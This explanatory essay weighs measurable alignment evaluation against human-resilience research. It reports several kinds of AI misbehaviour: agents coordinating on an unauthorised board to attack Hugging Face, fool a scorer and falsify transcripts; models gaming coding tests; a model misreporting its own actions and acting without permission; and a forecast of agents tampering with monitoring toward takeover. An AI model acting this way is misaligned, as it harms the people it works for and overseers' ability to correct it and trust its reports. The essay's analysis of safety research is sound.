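# Measurable Alignment Evaluation or Human Resilience: Which AI Safety Research Should Come First?

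## What the two research programmes are and where they part

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, or how to limit the harm when prevention fails. In one programme, researchers test whether a model is honest, or whether it does only the tasks it has permission to do, and then try to improve the result. Another programme tries to help the people and institutions that use AI withstand harms that build up through ordinary use, such as dependence, manipulation and loss of judgement. People in the field disagree about which programme should get researchers and money first.

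A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A student starts using a chatbot for coursework in September, and by December she talks to it every day, about a quarrel with a flatmate and about whether to change her degree. Every reply passes all the developer's safety tests, and none is abusive or false or tells her to do anything dangerous. By May she has mostly stopped asking her friends for advice, sees them less, and puts off decisions until she has discussed them with the chatbot. No single reply caused this. It is also unclear whether she has been harmed, since students can drift apart from friends without using a chatbot, and the chatbot may have helped her through a bad winter.

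### The terms

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system acts as its developers and users intend, or according to values they endorse. Suppose the student shows the chatbot an essay with a weak argument, and the developer wants it to give honest feedback. A chatbot that points out the weakness is aligned in this respect. Praising the essay to please her would be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

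The definition leaves open whose intentions and values count, which conceals much disagreement. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that "alignment" can refer to. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns powerful future systems that might pursue goals of their own against human interests. The student's chatbot does well on task reliability and may do badly on social judiciousness, while her case has no bearing on takeover. A researcher could therefore correctly call her case a failure of alignment, but the label would not make the failure easier to find, because somebody would still have to study the student.

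An *alignment evaluation* is a test that scores how a model tends to behave, for example how often it flatters. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a capability evaluation that the institute built. It tests whether an AI system can secretly copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while it completes a legitimate task and another model watches for misconduct. A system might succeed at this but never attempt it in ordinary use.

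*Interaction harm* develops through repeated exchanges between a person and an AI system, rather than from one bad output. For example, some users form a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot, which can leave them open to manipulation. *Diffuse harm* reaches many people in small or slow amounts, with no single event or output to blame. Widespread overreliance would be an example, because errors that nobody can trace would accumulate as millions of people each checked their work a little less carefully. If the student's story describes a harm, it is an interaction harm, and it would also be a diffuse harm if students everywhere experienced milder versions. A harm can also be diffuse without being an interaction harm. For example, a flood of AI-generated text may degrade public debate for people who have never used a chatbot.

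*Human resilience* is the ability of people and institutions to avoid, withstand and recover from harms caused by AI. For example, a dermatologist shows resilience by keeping to a correct diagnosis after an AI system recommends a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole societies, with examples ranging from screening DNA orders to media literacy programmes. Some writers use the term more broadly. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, for instance, counts the safety of the models themselves as part of resilience.

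### What the work consists of

A typical alignment evaluation has a scenario, a response from the model, a grader and a score. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates nearly all of this. A researcher describes the behaviour of interest, such as sycophancy towards a user with delusions. A language model turns the description into detailed scenarios, each with a simulated user. A model then plays that user in conversation with the model under test, and a judge model reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

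Gupta and colleagues ran 100 conversations for each behaviour on each of 16 models, and repeated the whole process so that it was done three times. To check the grader, they marked 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Scores varied widely between the models tested. In figures from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an elicitation rate of 0.88 for delusional sycophancy, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had 0.02. Those models date from 2025, so the scores are now of little use for deciding which model to buy. The method is still attractive because it takes days to set up and a developer can run it again after every change to a model.

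Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a related tool that covers many behaviours at once, comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scored dimensions. Its conversations end after 30 turns by default. If the student sends 20 messages a day, she passes that limit on the second day and has sent about 3,600 messages after six months.

Resilience projects study people and, like public health trials, have a population, an exposure, an intervention and an outcome. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) analysed the answers of 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The exposure was a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to shift the participant's view on a political topic. The intervention was a short warning beforehand that language models may have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of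 an issue. The outcome was the change in participants' stated attitudes from before the conversation to after it. The warning reduced this change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. General trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did more than make people distrust the technology. But participants answered straight after one conversation, with the warning fresh in their minds, whereas the student has had months of conversations with a chatbot that nobody told to persuade her of anything.

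In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, most of them aged 13 to 15. Some of the pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, but half of these suggestions left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor suggestions, compared with 67% in the comparison group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the comparison group. The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so differences between the classes may account for part of the gap.

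For the outcome itself, Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a measure that works across many tasks. Take only the cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Let *B* be the share of these that a person gets right before seeing the advice, and *C* the share that the same person gets right afterwards. Then

*change = C − B*

gives the shift that goes with the bad advice. If the student gets 80% of such problems right on her own and 60% after reading the chatbot's answers, the change is −20 percentage points. The split matters because a low *C* alone could just mean that the problems were hard. Someone who ignores all advice would look perfectly resilient on this measure, which is why Liu also asks for performance on the cases where the AI is right.

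For longer exposures, Liu divides later performance by performance before the advice went bad, and averages the shortfall over the period. The method is sensible but hard to apply to the student, because nobody assessed her judgement in September and there is no known correct answer to whether she should change her degree.

### Four levels of evidence

A claim about the student and a test of the chatbot rest on different kinds of evidence. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels and audits how well existing benchmarks cover a model's interaction with its users.

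| Level | What researchers examine | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training has put into the model | Whether training rewarded agreement with users |
| Response | Single outputs under fixed inputs | Whether each reply is honest and harmless |
| Interaction | Exchanges over many turns | Whether the chatbot defers to her more as the months pass |
| Deployment | The product in its setting, with its users, rules and oversight | How the app, with its memory and reminders, treats students like her |

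They write the relation between the levels as *B = f(M, S, C)*. The letters have new meanings here. *B* is the behaviour of the system in use, *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding around the model (its instructions, memory, search tools and interface), and *C* is the context (who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision). Because behaviour depends on all three, someone who knows only the weights cannot work out how the system will behave.

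In their medical example, two clinics use the same model. The first clinic's software passes a doctor's question straight to the model and returns the first reply. The second clinic's software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. A question about a drug interaction therefore gets an immediate answer at the first clinic and a request for more information at the second. Since the weights are the same, no test of the weights can tell the clinics apart. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that this limits what one may conclude from tests of models. If a model flatters its users regardless of the software around it, a test of single responses may well detect this.

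Even *B*, though, describes a system. The change in the student's friendships is a consequence of *B*, and evidence about it has to come from her.

### Measurable or not, in the model or in people

That last step is one reason people tend to confuse whether something is easy to measure with whether it is a fact about a model. Facts about models and facts about people can each be easy or hard to measure. But the familiar scores are scores of models, so "measurable" comes to sound like "in the model", and research on people sounds vague by comparison.

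The rate at which an evaluation elicits sycophancy is a measurable property of a model. Effects on people can also be measured. Orchinik and Rand, for example, measured the effect of a warning on political attitudes, with a confidence interval.

It is hard to measure how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it acknowledges that a model can often deduce from artificial details that it is in a test, which prevents researchers from observing its general behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that this *evaluation awareness* has become more common. Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. The AI Security Institute plans tests for models that take a forbidden action with very low probability. If a model does something once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 100 conversations will miss it about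 99% of the time.

The student's dependence on the chatbot is an example of the remaining combination, since it is hard to measure and occurs in a person. Researchers have no agreed scale for it, and they can't observe how she would have fared if she had spent the year without the chatbot.

Whether research is measurable is a separate question from whether it studies models or people, so a preference for measurable work is not yet a reason to fund research on models over research on people. A funder who cares most about deceptive models may end up paying for some of the least measurable work in the field.

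### What the dispute is about

Few people in this debate deny that both sorts of harm are real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) led, is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of research, beside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control, on the grounds that prevention alone has proved insufficient. A case like the student's falls under several pillars. The agenda's priorities for mental health include methods to measure and prevent sycophancy, cautious real-world trials modelled on clinical trials, and monitoring to identify vulnerable users. The AI Security Institute also works on both alignment evaluation and resilience. It plans to test models' tendency to subvert controls, and in 2025 it added a programme on societal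 resilience.

The disagreement is about where the next researcher or the next $10 million should go, which doesn't depend only on which harm is worse. Someone who thinks deceptive models are the greater danger might still give the next grant to resilience if many good teams already work on deception and hardly any work on dependence. It might also make sense to pay for sycophancy tests even if the main worry is the student, because a developer might be able to correct the fault for every user in a single update.

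There are three main positions. Those who would put measurable alignment first argue that researchers can use a repeatable score to tell whether they are improving the behaviour of systems that could do great damage. Those who would put human resilience first argue that harms like the student's build up in ways that tests of models don't detect, and that some failures will get past any test. Others argue that institutions matter more than either programme, because laws, markets and company incentives determine which models people get and how much they come to depend on them.

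Values account for some of this, in particular how much weight a person gives to unlikely catastrophes against common, smaller losses. Much of it, however, turns on points of fact:

- Whether a good score on an alignment evaluation predicts how the model will behave outside the test. The less it does, the less it helps that the work is measurable.
- How much harm everyday use has done so far, and to how many people. The student is imaginary, and the case for resilience is weaker if few real users resemble her.
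- Whether researchers can detect small effects across millions of people while there is still time to act on them.
- Whether money spent on changing a model protects more people, and for longer, than the same money spent on preparing them. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, which leaves open what remains of a workshop after a school year.
- Whether either programme can achieve much while the companies and public bodies that would have to use its results have little reason to do so.

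## The case for putting measurable alignment first

People who would put measurable alignment first can accept that the student's year with the chatbot harmed her and still argue that the next grant should go to measurable alignment. They have five independent arguments for this, and two events in 2026 gave them new examples to cite. In July, hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at another company, and in September OpenAI cancelled a model that had done badly on alignment tests.

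### Mistakes that nobody can correct

People can learn from some failures in time to prevent others like them. If a university notices that first-year students are withdrawing from their friends, it can change its advice, and the developer can change the app. Those changes come too late for these students but help the next year's. People might not get that chance with a powerful AI system that had goals of its own. If it controlled so much money, computing power or weaponry that they could no longer switch it off or retrain it, they would have no way to apply what they had learned.

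A small chance of losing control of AI can outweigh a certain harm that society can correct, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a diffuse harm takes away 1% of what a society values each year, and the society needs 20 years to correct it. The total loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years' worth of value. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of AI, and that this would destroy everything of value for 500 years. The expected loss is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 years' worth, more than twice as much.

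The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek control is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to acquire them whatever its ultimate goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends this view. One objection is that a moderate amount of power would serve most goals just as well, and that fighting humanity would take a lot of resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it would take few resources for a system far more capable than people, and that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no point at which more power stops helping. Another objection is that a trained system may follow a bundle of habits without pursuing any overall goal. They reply that training selects habits because they are useful, and that seeking power may be one of those habits.

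Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this argument credible, but not established. They also say that society could not restrain a sufficiently powerful system that wanted to disempower humanity. This is true by definition, since "sufficiently powerful" means that nobody could restrain it, and it leaves open whether anyone will build such a system.

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, could exploit flaws in software. It meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share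 AI models and data, even though some recognised that this was outside their assigned task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the attack feels more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could tamper with the company's monitoring and the training of later models until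 the company, and governments that relied on its systems, had in effect handed over control. Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this clear.

Most of that sequence is a forecast, and the incident itself was not irreversible. The attack wound down when many of the agents' runs ended, and investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. Many of the agents had also received tasks that were impossible as set, and were looking for a way to pass. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will cooperate against their instructions, but weaker evidence that they will try to keep power. The evidence came from a capability evaluation that went wrong and the investigation that followed, so the incident is also not an example of an alignment evaluation giving early warning.

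### One change for every user

If a developer trains a model to stop flattering people, everyone who uses the new version benefits, including those who have never heard of sycophancy. If the work costs $5 million and the model has 100 million users, that is five cents per user, and less as the number of users grows. A workshop like Clerc and colleagues' needs a room and a teacher for every class, so if it costs $10 per pupil, it will still cost about that much per pupil after reaching a million of them.

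Developers can change a model's behaviour substantially from one version to the next. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that improvement carries over to ordinary work, every customer who switches to Astra benefits without having to learn anything.

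However, a bad update, such as one that made a chatbot slightly more flattering, would also reach everyone at once. And a good update improves only one company's products. If the student moves to a rival chatbot, she loses the improvement, but she would keep a habit of checking answers.

### Results that can turn out to be wrong

Researchers who favour measurable work argue that a field makes progress by finding out that it was wrong, so they should choose questions on which they can be proved wrong. For example, another team can test the claim that a new version of a model deceives users less often than the last one, and may find that it is false. It is harder to say what would refute the claim that chatbots are weakening students' judgement, because researchers can't compare two versions of the same student.

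In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), the alignment researcher Leike gives examples of misalignment from the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers or actions). OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often passed coding tasks by gaming the tests meant to check its work. Developers can try to correct faults this specific, and Leike now thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

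A measurement can also change what a company does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The model had fallen short of the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

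This is the best example supporting the argument. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something commercially valuable because of a poor result. The result was informative partly because it showed a decline. If every new model had scored better than the last, outsiders might reasonably suspect that the company was choosing tests its models would pass.

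But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass. Outsiders can refute a company's results only if they can repeat the tests or inspect the evidence, and so far they do this on the company's terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the period to be examined and could redact anything not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry while restricting it, and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically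 and to investigate how training produced the motives behind the worst of them. The tests also may not be valid. The reviewer in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* rejects any general conclusion about alignment from scores on everyday tasks.

Concern about users can also lead a company to hold back a product, even when no one has measured a fault in the model. OpenAI indefinitely halted work on a sexually explicit chatbot in March 2026, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The company wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, because hard data were lacking. Halting the chatbot, a side project, was a smaller sacrifice than the other decision, which concerned the company's next main model.

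### Safeguards that rely on the models

Later safety work will use AI. A university trying to identify students becoming dependent on chatbots would probably use a model for this, since no team of counsellors could read millions of conversations. If the model misreports what it finds, the programme will fail however well its staff designed it. Work that relies on models to grade other models or check code for security flaws can fail in the same way. On this argument, making models trustworthy should come first because so much other safety work will depend on them.

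To investigate the July incident, Wijk and colleagues had to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also done extensive research into falsifying their own transcripts to deceive the automatic scorer, and human investigators would have to rely on the same records.

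Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI responded by strengthening both containment and alignment. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training, during which the company tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the company would act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

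This argument is strong for safeguards that involve AI but weak for others. A teacher can make students attempt a problem before they open a chatbot, and a friend can notice that a student has stopped calling, whether or not the chatbot is honest.

### Who else would do the work

Institutions already exist to deal with harms to people. The student's university has a counselling service, and doctors, schools and consumer protection agencies have budgets, legal powers and long experience of problems such as gambling and drinking. None of these bodies is equipped to find out whether a model conceals its actions. Supporters of this view argue that if alignment specialists leave their field to study dependence, they will duplicate work others could do, and nobody will replace them.

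Few people study AI safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that under 1% to 2% of AI publications concern safety. But these estimates compare safety with all other AI work, so they don't show whether alignment is more neglected than resilience.

Alignment may not be the more neglected problem. Institutions that could work on human resilience have not necessarily done so, and a school counsellor may know nothing about how a chatbot keeps its users. But alignment has wealthy sponsors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies want models that do what customers ask, because customers will pay more for them. Developers would therefore do some alignment work without any grant. The argument that alignment is neglected is more convincing for work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring.

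### Whether enough research would solve the problem

Several of these arguments rest on a view about tractability, which is how far extra effort helps. If AI systems fail because researchers don't yet know how to train and test them, then enough technical work would presumably solve the problem, though it might take a very large amount. Social problems may not be solvable this way. For instance, stopping countries from racing each other into dangerous uses of AI might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, which perhaps no amount of research could produce.

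Research on a less likely danger could still be the better investment if it removes a large enough share of the risk. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 2% and the chance of a catastrophic social breakdown is 20%. If $10 million of research removed one hundredth of the smaller risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. If the same money removed only one part in 2,000 of the larger risk, it would lower the chance by 0.01 points.

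Some researchers think effort makes a large difference. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, who considers the risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that it could be brought down to 7%. But his optimism about the technical problem depends partly on politics, because that estimate assumes political will for international coordination as well as heavy investment in safety.

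People also disagree about how much work remains. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal Anthropic document, argues that the problem is unsolved even though most current language models are fairly well aligned. A developer's models could therefore score well today while much of the alignment work remains.

The tractability argument also has a gap. A funder needs to know how much the next $10 million would help, and whether a finite amount of work would completely solve a problem is poor evidence of that. If only a complete solution prevents a takeover, and that solution is still far away, a grant may change very little. A social problem might never be fully solved and yet respond well to partial measures, such as the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested.

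### Irreversible harm without misalignment

AI can cause permanent harm without being misaligned, so the argument from irreversibility isn't decisive. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it had planned to publish. Altman was worried about misuse, and he noted that nobody can take weights back once they are out. A model released this way could do exactly what its users asked and still cause harm that its developer couldn't stop.

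Harms that build up slowly can also be permanent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how repeated disruptions caused by AI could weaken one part of society after another until a further shock makes several collapse together. People might also gradually lose their influence and be unable to regain it. In the calculation above, the diffuse harm was smaller because the society corrected it after 20 years. If it lasted for the full 500, the loss would be 0.01 × 500 = 5 years' worth, ten times the expected loss from a takeover.

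Defenders of the argument can reply that people have many chances to intervene in a slow process and few or none in a sudden one. That is a good reply if somebody notices the slow process and is able to act. The two kinds of harm then differ in how much time there is to correct them, and how much time there is for diffuse harms is an empirical question.

Many alignment failures are also easy to reverse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonest about its actions and withheld the model from the public. A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users. Irreversibility is a good reason to study how very capable systems might escape control, but a much weaker reason to test everyday behaviour, which is easiest to test.

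### Alignment and misuse

Successful alignment could also make misuse easier. A person can carry out a long plan with a powerful system only if it follows instructions, and the person an aligned system obeys may want to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques therefore plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse as they reduce the risk of AI takeover. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass people in virtually all intellectual work, and they expect any such tradeoff to be less severe for present models.

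The tradeoff does not follow from the definition of alignment. An AI system is always aligned with the goals of some group. If the group is the staff of one company, they could use the system against everybody else, but if it includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left out. But developers cannot fix the choice of group permanently. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then use its predictions as the reward when training the first. The procedure works whoever the raters are. A government that took over the company could repeat it with its own raters, and so could a thief who had copied the weights. Ordinary users have less access, but they can try *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to disregard its safety training. No company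 has prevented these entirely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. A technique that cut the chance of a takeover from 5% to 2% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 2% would still be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad. They also think that partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making a system obedient to whoever controls it.

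Another reply is to favour work that gives nobody finer control over a model. Robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, is one candidate. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also drawn about twice as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Alignment and resistance to misuse therefore improved together, at least in that generation. Evaluations also fit well, because a test that detects deception does not in itself help anyone steer a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want such tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

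Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't protect against misuse by a model's designers, though, because they can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest addressing that danger through governance. Slowing the race between developers, or requiring outside assessment before release, should reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. They see this as a substantial, though not conclusive, reason to give such measures more weight than narrow technical work.

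## The case for putting human resilience first

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected people from that model but could do nothing about models other companies had already published, or about what people did with models it had released earlier. People who would put human resilience first cite this limit, arguing that a society has to cope with whatever AI systems are in use, including badly aligned ones and well-aligned ones that obey criminals. They also argue that some people already need help.

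### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so nobody can take it back once it is released, and small teams can cheaply remove its safety training. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

Dangerous abilities would spread even if nobody published model weights, because the cost of reproducing them falls. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and regulators would have many more developers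 to watch.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that a government can follow the most advanced systems by looking for the largest computing clusters, which stay rare. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when that ability is widely available an *adaptation buffer*. She would use this time to prepare, for instance by helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and she accepts limited restrictions that extend it.

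On this view, how well a society has prepared affects which models it can safely accept. In the release test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the risk a release creates depends on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability the model provides, and how much risk is acceptable depends on societal resilience. The same model could therefore be safe to release in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but unsafe in one that doesn't.

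Many harms also depend as much on how people use a technology as on the technology itself. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* goes further, saying that the greatest risks of new technologies rarely come from the technology itself. Bernardi and colleagues compare AI with cars. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, and most of the cars involved had presumably responded correctly to their drivers. People can misuse aligned models too, so preparation would be useful even if alignment research succeeded, and more useful if it failed.

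### From a cloned voice to lost savings

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to a harm into five stages. Somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and this leads to further losses, called the impact. Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two stages by training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. *Adaptation* means reducing the damage that follows once a capability has been developed and has spread. People can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

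Their worked example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The same steps apply to voice-clone fraud. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes this fraud as already widespread in scams on families. Suppose a fraudster copies the student's voice from videos she has posted, then phones her grandmother in that voice and begs for £3,000 to get out of trouble abroad.

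| Step | Aim | Stolen company secrets | Voice-clone fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer attempts | Make staff contact details harder to find | Keep recordings and family phone numbers off public pages; prosecute fraudsters |
| Defend | Fewer successes | Train staff to spot false emails; let very few people open sensitive files | Agree a family password; ring the student back on her usual number |
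| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Keep some misleading documents on the company's servers | Have the bank trace and return the money |

The effects of the steps multiply, because

*expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success*

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls a year in one city, 2% succeed, and each success costs a family £3,000, for a total loss of £600,000. If avoidance halves the number of calls, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the loss per success, the total falls to 5,000 × 1% × £1,500 = £75,000, an eighth of the original. So even three mediocre measures could achieve a lot together. But calls cost fraudsters almost nothing, so they might respond to a lower success rate by making more of them.

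The password works whichever company made the cloning software, and it would also work against a human impressionist. If the company had trained its software to refuse such requests, the fraudster could have used another product. Researchers would need to run trials to find out whether a frightened grandmother would remember to ask for the password. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well resilience measures work against AI.

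The scheme covers harms that nobody intends. In another of Bernardi and colleagues' examples, organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until people no longer oversee the important ones. The scheme is harder to apply to the student's year with the chatbot, because defence means preventing an initial harm and hers did not occur on any particular day. They acknowledge that what counts as the initial harm in an accident is partly a matter of choice, and that AI often contributes to harm less directly than smoking does. Her university could still choose an event to treat as the initial harm, such as a student no longer asking anyone else for advice, and look for ways to make it less likely.

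Because threats change, a society has to repeatedly identify and forecast risks, compare possible responses, put some of them into practice and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues define *resilience* as the capacity to keep doing this. In their terms, the family password is an adaptation. A society is resilient if it has people who notice a new kind of fraud, think of passwords, and check whether passwords help.

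### Acting without agreement about the risks

The calculation in favour of alignment depends on the probability of losing control of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can estimate it reliably. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from an exact model of the game. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the invented chance of 1 in 1,000 were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from a takeover would fall from 0.5 years' worth of value to 0.005, far below the 0.2 years lost to the diffuse harm.

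Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, because they would help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the capacity to respond, for instance through technical expertise in government and AI literacy
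- developing early warning systems, defences against known risks, and protections for whistleblowers

The remaining group includes open releases of models and competition between developers. These measures would give more people the means to defend themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the same measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Here, building resilience and preventing a takeover may require opposite policies.

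The main alternative is *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it relies too heavily on one barrier. If a thief copies the weights, or training suddenly becomes cheaper, a society that has neglected its other defences is exposed. If many hospitals and banks depend on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can use it against all of that model's customers.

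In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions could delay the spread of the most advanced abilities only briefly, because publicly available ones are at most a few months behind. Their main precedent is computer security. Internet worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. The response was to pay people for reporting flaws, test software automatically and repair it faster, rather than restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders could use them better than attackers could because they had deeper access to their own systems.

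The precedent may not carry over to biology. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

People can accept the policies without accepting that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy. If AI is abnormal, it is even more important that defences keep up with attacks.

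Supporters of resilience also doubt that existing institutions will deal with harms to people anyway. An American president can restrict an AI company by order, but resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the federal government is bad at this. Bengio and colleagues add that no single organisation has much reason to pay for resilience, because its benefits are spread so widely.

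### Cognitive security

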